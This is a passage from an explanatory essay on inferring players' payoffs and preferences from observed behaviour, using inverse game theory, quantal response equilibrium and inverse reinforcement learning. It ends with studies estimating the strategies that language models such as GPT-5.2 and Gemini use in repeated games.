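The column player's condition has the same form. If every payoff is zero, both sides of each condition are zero whatever the players do, so a game in which nobody cares about the outcome fits any behavior.

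Many other games remain possible. If two players always defect, the inequality shows only that each prefers P to S. They may be selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma, or each may dislike unequal payoffs enough to cooperate if the other does, but expect the other to defect.

Randomized play reveals a little more. Take Shachat and colleagues' matching game, where the row player wins one point for matching on Left and two for matching on Right, and each player chooses Left two-thirds of the time in equilibrium. If q is the column player's probability of choosing Left, the row player is willing to randomize only if

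q × [u(L, L) − u(R, L)] = (1 − q) × [u(R, R) − u(L, R)].

At q = 2/3, the second difference must be twice the first. All these payoffs for the row player satisfy the condition (the row player's move comes first):

| Row player's payoffs | L, L | L, R | R, L | R, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual game | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Higher stakes | 13 | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| Prefers not to match | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
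| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column player's choices reveal one ratio of the row player's payoff differences and nothing about the column player's own payoffs. If the row player's payoff for matching on Right changed to 4 points and the column player's payoffs stayed the same, the column player would choose Left 80 percent of the time in the new equilibrium, while the row player would still choose Left two-thirds of the time.

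Assuming that the game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) determines all four payoffs in this example, except for an added constant and a scale factor. But the scale factor can be negative, so the researcher still can't tell which player wants to match.

### Keeping every game that fits

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, estimate the feasible set, which contains all the payoffs that fit the players' equilibrium behavior. They record how often the players choose each action and keep every game in which those frequencies would be an equilibrium. They measure error as the largest distance from any game in either the estimated or the true set to the nearest game in the other.

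Rare actions can make this error large. Suppose the column player always makes the same move. If the row player always chooses Right, then Right's payoff must be at least as high as Left's. But if the row player chooses Left on average once in a thousand rounds, an exact equilibrium requires the two payoffs to be equal. There is a 37 percent chance that Left never appears in 1,000 rounds, and the researcher would then include in the set many games that don't belong there. Left could be even rarer, so no fixed number of rounds is always enough.

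The problem becomes manageable if every action that the players use has a probability of at least π. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed is then

ln(1/f)/ln(1/(1 − π)) + (n + ln(1/f))/h²,

where n is the number of actions each player has, h is the acceptable error and f is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The first term is for finding out which actions the players use. With π = 0.01 and f = 0.05, it is about 300 rounds. The second is for estimating how often they use them, and halving h quadruples it.

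Alternatively, the researcher can allow players to earn up to t less than they would from their best response. Rare actions then matter less, and for small h the requirement is about (n + ln(1/f))/(h² × t). Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case. More data helps the researcher find the set's boundaries but doesn't shrink the set, so the all-zero game always remains in it.

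### Predicting without choosing payoffs

In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) aim to predict behavior without first deciding which payoffs are correct. They describe each outcome by known features, such as each player's money, and assume utility is a weighted sum of these features. A player's regret is the average amount they would have gained by replacing one action with another. In a correlated equilibrium, players may coordinate through a signal such as a traffic light, and none can gain by departing from it.

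Waugh and colleagues require that their prediction involve no more regret than the observed play, whatever the weights are. Infinitely many predictions usually qualify, so they choose the most random one, meaning the one with maximum entropy. Of the qualifying predictions, it has the smallest worst-case error, measured by the logarithm of the predicted probabilities.

They apply a similar condition to new games with the same features, but the original data may not contain enough information for a prediction. For example, suppose two players always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and S = 12. If each round is an equilibrium and each player puts weight w on the other's points, w must be at least 0.36. If T rises to 60, players with w = 0.8 would still cooperate, but players with w = 0.5 would defect on a cooperator. No single prediction is correct for both values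 of w, so the method has to allow some violation of the condition, at a penalty that the researcher chooses.

With many players, even listing the payoffs is difficult. Twenty players with two actions each have about a million possible outcomes. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) studied succinct games, where a few parameters determine all the payoffs, such as a traffic game in which travel time depends only on how many drivers take each road. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) explains that a manageable number of linear constraints then describes every game that fits the observed play, provided the researcher knows the game's structure and can calculate expected payoffs efficiently. This solves the computational problem, but several games may still fit.

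### Learning from mistakes

A player who never makes mistakes reveals which actions are best but not by how much. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players follow the logit rule, so they sometimes choose worse actions, but they choose an action less often the worse it is. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) show in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* that such mistakes make it easier to learn the payoffs of a player who responds to another player's announced strategy.

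If p is the row player's probability of choosing Left, the logit rule implies that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ × (expected payoff from Left − expected payoff from Right).

The row player's expected payoffs depend on how often the column player chooses each action. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the row player's choices are evidence about their own payoffs. A game with all-zero payoffs also no longer fits every pattern of play, because it predicts that players choose all their actions equally often.

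*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses these equations to recover payoffs in zero-sum games when λ is known. If the players have m and n actions, there are m × n payoffs but only m + n − 2 equations. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features. The weights have a unique solution if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights. This requirement is called the rank condition.

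In the earlier game, suppose the researcher knows that it is zero-sum and that failing to match is worth nothing. The unknowns are a, the row player's payoff from matching on Left, and b, the payoff from matching on Right. If the row player chooses Left 48 percent of the time, the column player chooses it 64 percent of the time, and λ = 1, the equations are

0.64a − 0.36b = ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.080

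−0.48a + 0.52b = ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575.

The solution is a = 1.03 and b = 2.06, close to the actual values of 1 and 2. But small sampling errors can change the estimates a lot. If the row player had chosen Left 50 percent of the time, the estimates would have been 1.48 and 2.63. Even with 600 rounds, an error of 2 percentage points is quite likely.

Ordinary matching pennies, where a = b, fails the rank condition. Both players choose each action half the time whatever the stakes, so the equations show only that a and b are equal. Dropping the zero-sum assumption creates a similar problem in any game with two players and two actions, because there is only one equation for each player's two payoff differences.

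### What fixes the scale

Logit choices depend only on the product of λ and the payoffs, so a researcher who doesn't know λ needs another assumption to set the scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates λ and the payoff weights together by assuming that the overall size of the weights is known, for instance that their squares add up to one. It also requires the rank condition and play that isn't uniformly random.

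In the example, if the data imply that λa = 1 and λb = 2, this convention gives a = 0.45, b = 0.89 and λ = 2.24. A researcher who assumed that the weights were five times larger would get payoffs five times as high and a λ one-fifth as large, but the same ratio of b to a. An experimenter could avoid assuming a scale by adding a known sum of money to one outcome and measuring the change in the log-odds. This would give λ per dollar if players value only their own money and value each dollar equally.

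### Can QRE explain anything?

The logit rule is one of many models of mistakes. The general version of QRE adds a random error to each action's payoff, and the player chooses the action with the highest total. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proved that this version can fit any behavior in any game with a finite number of actions, as long as each player sometimes chooses every available action. This is true even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

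For example, suppose Right pays 1 point more than Left, yet a player chooses Left 90 percent of the time. Their construction can explain this by giving Right no error and Left an error of +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1. The average error is zero, but Left looks better 90 percent of the time. Playing the same game again can't disprove this explanation.

If errors are independent and have the same distribution for every action, as in the logit rule, players must choose better actions more often, which makes the example impossible. But in a symmetric game with two actions, the logit version may still rule out very little. Haile and colleagues recommend simulating the outcomes a model allows before treating a good fit as evidence for it. They also recommend testing whether the model predicts how behavior changes between related games.

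Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, accepted an earlier version of this objection. They proposed a restricted model in which players choose better actions more often and choose an action more often when its payoff rises. *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes an experiment in which no version of this model fits participants' choices, so the model can be proved wrong. Although restricted, the model isn't just a special case of the original theory, because it allows some behavior that random payoff errors cannot produce, as *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) notes.

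Other researchers vary the payoffs and assume that each player's errors have the same distribution in every game. Under that assumption, reducing Right's advantage in the example could not make Left less common. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) developed a test of this kind in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*. It doesn't assume a particular error distribution, but it does treat money as utility.

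Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) relaxed both assumptions in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. In their matching pennies experiment, the test rejected QRE for 70 percent of participants under the usual restrictive assumptions but only 30 percent under the flexible ones. Very small and very large errors were more common than the logit rule predicts, and moderate errors were less common. Participants also tended to choose the action at the top of the screen, which in a single game could look like a preference for that action's payoffs.

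The flexible model still assumes that utility depends only on the player's own money, so some of the remaining 30 percent may have cared about the other player's payoff. Hoelzemann and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for rejection.

### Variables that affect only one player

Researchers who study firms can't usually set the payoffs, but they can look for variables that directly affect only one firm's payoff. This is called an exclusion restriction. For example, an airline's decision to serve a market may depend on how far the market is from its existing network. A rival's distance from the market should affect that decision only by changing the chance that the rival enters. If the rival is too far away to enter, researchers can use the airline's decision to infer the value of serving the market alone.

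Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, show what can go wrong without such variables. In their example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns g minus its cost if it enters alone and loses its cost if both enter. The firms know both costs, which vary randomly and can be negative, but the researcher observes only who enters.

When both costs are between 0 and g, each firm wants to enter only if the other stays out. There are two Nash equilibria without randomizing, one for each firm entering alone, and the researcher needs another assumption to predict which will occur. Cautious firms might both stay out because each fears that the other will enter. If costs follow independent standard normal distributions, these two explanations produce the same data:

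| | Cautious firms, g = 1 | Nash equilibrium, g = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Both enter | 25% | 25% |
| One enters | 61% | 61% |
| Neither enters | 14% | 14% |
| Neither enters after a subsidy | 16% | 8% |

The subsidy pays the first firm 0.5 for entering alone. A researcher who wrongly assumed Nash equilibrium would underestimate g by more than two-thirds and predict that the subsidy would leave fewer markets unserved. The subsidy would actually leave more unserved, because it increases the number of markets where either firm could enter but both are too cautious to do so.

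An exclusion restriction can resolve this. When the second firm's costs are so high that it would never enter, the first firm behaves the same way under both explanations, so the researcher can recover g from its choices. The researcher can then check whether firms stay out when either could profitably enter alone. Kashaev and Salcedo prove a more general version of this result, but it requires variables that can take arbitrarily large or small values, and restrictions on the distribution of the unobserved costs. Experimenters can get the same kind of evidence by changing one player's payoffs.

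### Learning instead of equilibrium

Players who are still learning may not be in equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, studied advertisers who bid repeatedly for space beside search results. They assumed only that each advertiser's regret was small, where regret is how much worse the advertiser did than the best single bid would have done in hindsight, given the other advertisers' actual bids.

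Suppose that an advertiser's bids and two alternatives would have had these results:

| | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 10 | $10 |
| A higher fixed bid | 14 | $22 |
| A lower fixed bid | 6 | $4 |

If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between $1.50 and $3. Allowing up to $2 of regret per day widens the range to between $1 and $3.50. Nekipelov and colleagues estimate the whole set of values and regrets that fit the data. To get a single estimate, *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) uses the value that minimizes the player's regret.

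In data from Microsoft's auctions, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 percent below their estimated value. Some of each advertiser's listings had almost no regret, but most had substantial regret. The researchers interpret this as a sign that advertisers were still learning. It could also mean that the advertisers had goals or constraints the model left out, such as a limited budget.

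This method calculates regret as if the other players would have made the same moves whatever the player did. That may be reasonable for one advertiser among many, but not for two people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player who always cooperates with a GRIM partner earns 40 points per round. If the partner's moves stayed the same, defecting would have earned 50, so the player would appear to have 10 points of regret per round. A researcher might conclude that the player was still learning or cared about the partner, overlooking that defecting would have ended the partner's cooperation. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this by modeling how each move affects what happens later.

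## Inverse reinforcement learning in games with many moves

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a player's sequence of moves to infer what the player wants. Its basic model, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, as the continuation probability δ does in a supergame. A policy gives the player's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

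A repeated game against a partner with a known, fixed strategy is a Markov decision process. A GRIM partner, for example, has a cooperating state and a punishing state, and defecting against it moves it permanently to the punishing state.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to find every reward function that makes an observed policy optimal. Under such a function, the policy's action in each state must have an immediate reward plus discounted future value at least as high as that of any other action. As in one-shot games, a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy.

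### Players who make mistakes

The maximum-entropy version applies the logit rule to long-run values. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the causal form, in which players can't foresee chance events, the most popular approach to the problem. If r is the reward, the model calculates

Q(state, action) = r(state, action) + γ × expected V(next state)

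V(state) = (1/λ) × ln Σ exp(λ × Q(state, action)),

where the sum runs over the available actions. The player chooses each action with probability exp(λ × [Q − V]). The likelihood of a whole trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied in each round by the probability of the player's action and the probability of the next state. Only the action probabilities depend on the reward, so the researcher looks for the reward that makes the observed actions most likely.

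When chance plays no part, the number of rounds is fixed and there is no discounting, the likelihood of a trajectory is proportional to exp(λ × total reward). For a selfish player with λ = 0.1 who plays exactly two rounds against a GRIM partner, the probabilities are:

| Player's moves | Total points | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 80 | 22.3% |
| C, D | 90 | 60.5% |
| D, C | 62 | 3.7% |
| D, D | 75 | 13.5% |

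This player cooperates in the first round 83 percent of the time. A player with the same λ who considered only the current round would do so 27 percent of the time. A researcher who ignored the second round would mistake much of this difference for kindness.

### Different rewards, identical behavior

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a researcher can change the reward without changing the optimal policy. Give each state any number Φ, and add

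γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to every reward. Over a long sequence of moves, each state's Φ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only −Φ(starting state) remains, which is the same for every plan. They call this reward shaping. They also prove that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy unless the researcher knows more about the environment.

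Suppose that the partner punishes each defection for two rounds, whatever the player does meanwhile, and then cooperates again. The game has three states. Let γ be 0.75, and set Φ to 0 when the partner is cooperating, −14 in the first round of punishment and −8 in the second:

| Partner's state | Player's move | Next state | Points | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | C | Cooperating | 40 | 0 | 40 |
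| Cooperating | D | First punishment | 50 | −10.5 | 39.5 |
| First punishment | C or D | Second punishment | 12 or 25 | +8 | 20 or 33 |
| Second punishment | C or D | Cooperating | 12 or 25 | +8 | 20 or 33 |

The original reward describes a selfish player who cooperates only to avoid punishment, while the new one describes a player who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit them. Over three rounds, cooperating is worth 92.5 under either reward, and defecting and continuing to defect during the punishment is worth 82.8. The two players also make the same mistakes equally often, because shaping changes the value of both actions in a state by the same amount. But if they learn that the current round is the last, the selfish player prefers to defect and the other prefers to cooperate.

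A different discount factor can also separate them. At γ = 0.4, three rounds of defection are worth 64 to the selfish player and three rounds of cooperation are worth 62.4, so this player defects. With the new reward, defecting is worth only 58.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that observing logit players with the same reward in two environments is enough to determine that reward up to an added constant, if the environments differ suitably in their discount factors or transition probabilities. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if shaping can produce the same new reward in both environments.

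This can happen in the three-state example. Suppose we add −15 to the reward for defecting on a cooperator, 50 to both rewards in the first round of punishment, and −40 to both in the second. The discounted total of these changes is −15 + 50γ − 40γ², which is zero at both γ = 0.75 and γ = 0.5. Observing the player at those two values therefore can't reveal the change. Observing the player at a third discount factor would reveal it. Assuming that the reward depends only on the two players' current moves would also rule it out, since the additions in the two punishment rounds would then have to be equal.

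### Separating goals from planning ability

All of this assumes that the researcher knows how the player turns a reward into moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and show that any reward can explain any policy if the planner is unknown. Three explanations always work:

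| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Maximizes the immediate reward | 1 for whatever the player does, 0 for anything else |
| Minimizes the immediate reward | −1 for whatever the player does, 0 for anything else |

Observing the player in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the same constructions explain the additional behavior.

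We can't reject these explanations as contrived if we measure simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any planner and reward that explain the policy also generate it, so describing them can't take a much shorter program than describing the policy itself. The three explanations above need only a few more lines than the policy, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. For example, changing the signs of λ and every utility in the logit rule gives the same choice probabilities.

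These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen explanation a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that a sensible account of human goals and biases is more complex than the three explanations. Even if the conjecture is wrong, preferring simpler explanations does not substantially favor the sensible account.

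Their poker example shows how opposite goals can lead to the same move. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, and she calls even though Bob is betting very confidently. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want Bob to win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Seeing her play when she knows Bob's cards would help us infer her goal, but only if we assume that she pursues it competently.

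Researchers address the problem by making assumptions about planning, such as the logit rule with a positive λ. Other models include specific biases, such as short-sightedness, which researchers estimate together with the preferences. Experimenters can also measure how someone plans in a task with a known goal, then assume that they plan the same way elsewhere.

These assumptions can change the estimated motive. If we assume that a player looks only one round ahead, their cooperation with a GRIM partner implies that they put a weight of at least 0.36 on the partner's points, but the same moves are consistent with selfishness if the player plans for the whole supergame.

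### Several players with unknown rewards

In a Markov game, each player's reward and the next state can depend on everyone's actions. To infer one player's reward, the researcher has to know how the others would respond. For example, a player who always cooperates may be selfish if the partner plays GRIM but not if the partner plays ALLC, and the two partners behave identically until someone defects.

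Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the maximum-entropy approach to such games. They imagine players taking turns to revise their actions, each using the logit rule to respond to the others' current actions. The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of these actions. They maximize the product of each player's probability of taking the observed action given the others' actions, because the equilibrium's joint probabilities are hard to calculate. With enough data, this gives the same answer as maximizing the true likelihood.

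For each player, the method trains two models against each other. One generates actions, and the other, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from the recorded ones. The discriminator contains a reward estimate and a separate shaping term, which is meant to keep arbitrary shaping out of the reward estimate, since shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged in games too.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 200 recorded episodes, each 50 steps long, of artificial players trained with known rewards. In a task where three players had to cover three landmarks, the recorded players' average return was −43.2, compared with −47.5 for the new method, −52.8 for an earlier imitation method and −391.3 for random play. In a competitive task, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for the earlier method. A correlation of 0.69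 accounts for less than half the variation in the true reward, even though these players had been trained to maximize it.

### When the players could have chosen another equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the feasible set of reward functions when the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium. If no player randomizes, the observed equilibrium constrains a player's rewards only when everyone follows it or when that player alone deviates. The player's rewards when someone else deviates can take any value.

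They illustrate this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting stag together but either can hunt hare. If both always hunt stag, all three of these games fit:

| One hunter's reward | Actual game | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hunts stag, other hunts hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hunts hare, other hunts stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |
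| Equilibria without randomizing | Both stag, both hare | Both stag | Both stag, or one of each |

A hunter who expected the other to hunt hare would hunt hare too in the actual game, but would hunt stag in both alternatives. Requiring the rewards to support all of the actual game's equilibria would exclude the alternatives, but the researcher has seen only one of those equilibria.

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore turn to quantal response equilibrium, where mistakes reveal more about the payoffs. In their example, one hunter has λ = 0.5 and hunts stag 78 percent of the time, and the other has λ = 1 and hunts stag 89 percent of the time. If we know these values and that the game is symmetric, we can solve two equations to find that hunting stag is better by about 3 when the other hunter hunts stag, and hunting hare is better by about 1 when the other hunts hare. This rules out both alternatives,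 though it doesn't determine all four payoffs. If both hunters had the same λ and hunted stag equally often, the two equations would be identical, and we couldn't determine even these differences.

They also say that adding this kind of noise leaves only one equilibrium, but this is true only when there is enough noise. If both hunters had λ = 5, there would be one equilibrium in which they almost always hunt stag and another in which they almost always hunt hare. A researcher who had recovered the payoffs would still need to know which equilibrium to expect.

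### The min-max method

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, begin with a payoff formula that has unknown parameters. Their algorithm alternates between looking for changes of strategy that would benefit the players and adjusting the parameters to make those changes less attractive. It minimizes

Σ (payoff from the best deviation − payoff from the observed strategy),

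where the sum runs over the players. The minimum is zero if the observed play is an equilibrium for some values of the parameters.

Suppose that two players always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and put the same unknown weight w on each other's points. Defecting would gain each player 10 − 28w. Starting from w = 0, the algorithm would raise w to about 0.36, where defecting no longer brings a gain. Starting from w = 0.8, it would leave w unchanged. Both weights are in the feasible set, and the observed play gives no reason to prefer either.

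The algorithm finds suitable parameters in a manageable number of steps if the payoff formula meets certain conditions. Goktas and colleagues extend it to Markov games and to data that record only samples or totals of what players did. When the equilibrium is unobserved, the algorithm has to find both the equilibrium and the parameters, and Goktas and colleagues guarantee only a local solution.

They tested the basic method on 500 simulated games of each kind. In three kinds of market, they tried to recover the buyers' budgets, either alone or together with the buyers' valuations of the goods:

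| Buyers' utility | Budgets recovered | Budgets and valuations recovered | Remaining gain from deviating, both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 100% | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Leontief | 36.8% | 1% | 0.1949 |

In the linear markets with both unknown, the estimates were usually wrong, even though they made the observed behavior almost an equilibrium. An experimenter with real buyers would see the good fit but wouldn't know that the estimates were wrong.

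Goktas and colleagues also modeled the Spanish electricity market and predicted hourly prices. Their mean squared error was half that of ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. The test period was 2018 to 2020, but they describe fitting the final models with data from 2018, so the test may not have been entirely independent. Accurate price forecasts don't show that the estimated preferences are correct, because different parameters can fit the same behavior, as in the linear markets.

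### Social preferences as rewards

To estimate social preferences with these methods, a researcher can write the reward in each round as

r = x + w × y − k × |x − y|,

where x is the player's own payoff, y is the other person's, w is the weight on that payoff and k is the dislike of inequality. Setting the weight on the player's own payoff to one fixes the scale. (The Fehr-Schmidt function instead has separate weights for being ahead and behind.)

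If both players always receive the same payoff, the inequality term disappears and the reward is (1 + w)x, so choices depend only on λ × (1 + w). A selfish player with λ = 0.2 behaves exactly like someone with w = 1 and λ = 0.1, or a spiteful player with w = −0.5 and λ = 0.4. In Yu and colleagues' cooperative tasks, all the players share one reward, so even perfect recovery of that reward couldn't show whether they cared about each other. A fixed gap between the payoffs doesn't help, because it only adds a constant to the reward.

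We can learn more about players' preferences from games with a conflict of interest, but one set of payoffs may not be enough. In a single round of the usual prisoner's dilemma, cooperating instead of defecting changes the reward by −10 + 28w + 38k if the partner cooperates and by −13 + 25w − 38k if the partner defects. Someone with w = 0.2, k = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 cooperates about 49 percent of the time with a cooperator and 23 percent with a defector. Someone with w = −0.03, k = 0.26 and λ = 0.05 cooperates at about the same rates, but is slightly spiteful, dislikes inequality more and makes more mistakes. Changing the temptation payoff T can distinguish them if each player's λ stays the same, because it changes the reward from exploiting a cooperator by different amounts for the two players.

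## Estimating the strategies and preferences of language models

Researchers now apply these methods to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They use the same formulas as for people but must interpret the estimates differently.

### Runs of a model are not people

In an experiment with many human subjects, an estimated TFT share of 40 percent means that about 40 percent of the people use TFT. When one language model plays every supergame, the same estimate describes how the model's behavior varied from run to run. The model may have played a mixed strategy, picking a strategy at random at the start of each run. Or it may have followed a single rule that resembles TFT after some histories and GRIM after others. Bootstrapping the runs shows how precise the estimate is for that model and prompt, but even 1,000 runs are evidence about only one player.

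Most models also have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly the software picks each word. Temperature is different from ε and λ, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Suppose a model faces ten different decisions in which one option is better by one unit of utility. At a temperature of zero, it chooses the better option in eight and the worse option in two, however often the researcher repeats the questions. The logit estimate is λ = ln(8/2), or about 1.4, although nothing about the choices is random. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) therefore estimate λ from the choices and treat it as separate from the temperature, which they set at 0.6.

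In the studies that Abels and colleagues review, models' choices could also change with the order of the options, how researchers asked for a preference, and the reasoning settings. An estimate therefore describes a particular version of a model with a particular prompt.

Textbooks and websites describe the prisoner's dilemma and the success of tit-for-tat at length, so a model that cooperates first and then copies its partner may be reproducing advice from its training data. Leaving out the game's name and changing the payoffs makes this less likely, but a model can still recognize the payoff ordering T > R > P > S.

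Researchers can collect far more decisions from a model than from a person, and they can write any history into the prompt. A human participant may make only a few decisions after cd, but a researcher can collect 200 model responses to that history, which gives the cooperation rate a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. However, the model might respond differently to a history written into the prompt than to one its own choices had produced.

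### People and GPT-5.2 in the same supergames

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used the strategy frequency estimation method on both sides of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Of their 234 participants, 180 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 54 played against each other. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, with δ = 0.8. Each participant played seven supergames, and the AI started each one with no memory of the last.

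Participants who couldn't exchange messages with the AI cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. Those who could chat before the first round cooperated in 84 percent, and those who could chat before every round in 85 percent. In the table, each cell gives the estimated share for the people followed by the share for the AI, in percent. The last column covers people who chatted with a human partner before every round:

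| | No chat | Chat before first round | Chat before every round | Human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 40 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 5 |
| ALLC | 6 / 0 | 14 / 5 | 40 / 23 | 15 |
| TFT | 9 / 90 | 8 / 47 | 0 / 64 | 40 |
| GRIM | 40 / 8 | 56 / 43 | 12 / 0 | 28 |
| WSLS | 5 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 21 / 12 | 8 |
| T2 | 0 / 2 | 8 / 5 | 21 / 0 | 5 |
| Tremble (ε) | 17 / 3 | 9 / 2 | 10 / 3 | 9 |
| Rounds after a defection | 47 | 16 | 16 | 29 |

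The same model version played with and without chat, but the AI's estimated TFT share is 90 percent without chat and 47 percent with chat before the first round. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the difference to the histories of play it encountered. TFT and GRIM differ only when a partner defects and then cooperates again, so the estimates could change if people did this more or less often.

The conversation may also have changed the AI's strategy. In chats before the first round, about 10 percent of speakers' contributions described GRIM, compared with 1 percent in chats before every round. After a speaker announced GRIM before the first round, 92 percent of their later moves matched it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by playing the same sequence of partner moves against the AI after different conversations.

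The estimates for people are also hard to interpret. They suggest that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. But these two strategies differ only after a defection, and when chat was available, only 16 percent of rounds with the AI followed one. With chat before every round, cooperation broke down in about 120 of 378 supergames. The human defected first in 95 percent of these, so the AI defected first in at most about six.

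Most of the evidence that people used ALLC must therefore come from how they responded after the AI retaliated against their defection. Someone might accept this punishment and go back to cooperating, yet still retaliate against a partner who defected first. No strategy on the list does this, and ALLC may be the closest match. The comparison between partners also involved different laboratories and chat times. The much lower share of ALLD when people could chat with the AI is still convincing, because ALLD differs from the other strategies in the first round.

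### Labels from a classifier

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) assigned a strategy to each run separately. They simulated players who used ALLC, ALLD, TFT or WSLS, either without errors or with 5 percent noise, and trained several classifiers to identify the strategy from the moves. The best classifier, a neural network that processes the moves in order, identified the correct strategy about 94 percent of the time on the noisy data. They then applied it to repeated games between language models and kept only the runs in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9.

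The models date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. WSLS had the largest share for Llama 3.1 405B (47 percent) and GPT-4o (34 percent), and ALLC had the largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32 percent). For Mistral Large, the shares were 30 percent TFT, 26 percent ALLC, 24 percent WSLS and 20 percent ALLD.

The classifier's accuracy was measured on simulated players who each used one of the four strategies. It had no label for GRIM, although an earlier study cited by Anwar and Georgalos found that GPT-4 tended not to forgive a single defection. Some prompts told the models to be selfish and others to be cooperative, so the shares depend partly on how many runs used each prompt.

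When a run's moves fit several strategies, Huynh and colleagues gave it all of those labels and counted each one. This can make a model's behavior look more varied than it is. Suppose that 58 percent of a model's runs are unbroken mutual cooperation, which fits ALLC, TFT and WSLS, and the other 42 percent are unbroken defection, which fits only ALLD. If every run passed the confidence filter, the reported shares would be about 27 percent for each cooperative strategy and 20 percent for ALLD. These are close to the figures for Mistral Large.

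The models' strategies also varied with the language of the prompt. ALLD was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. In a related experiment, the researchers multiplied every penalty in the game by 0.1, 1 or 10. With the smallest penalties and a Vietnamese prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misunderstand the units and tried to maximize its penalties. A researcher who estimated preferences from those runs would conclude that the model preferred to lose points.

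### Searching for a program that predicts play

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for computer programs that predict a player's next move; they did not choose from a list of strategies. Their data came from 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 kinds of computer opponent, all with patterns a player could learn to exploit. The players were 411 people and four language models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model made 90,000 choices.

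The search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The researchers scored programs on how well they predicted moves that hadn't been used to fit them and how easy the code was to understand. For each player, they chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best. The best programs predicted play much better than a standard model of human learning, and at least as well as a neural network.

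All the chosen programs learn the value of each move from past rewards and try to predict the opponent. The programs for people and GPT-OSS track only how often the opponent plays each move. Those for the Gemini models track how often the opponent plays each move after each possible previous move, which takes nine frequencies. The program for GPT-5.1 uses a table with 27 entries.

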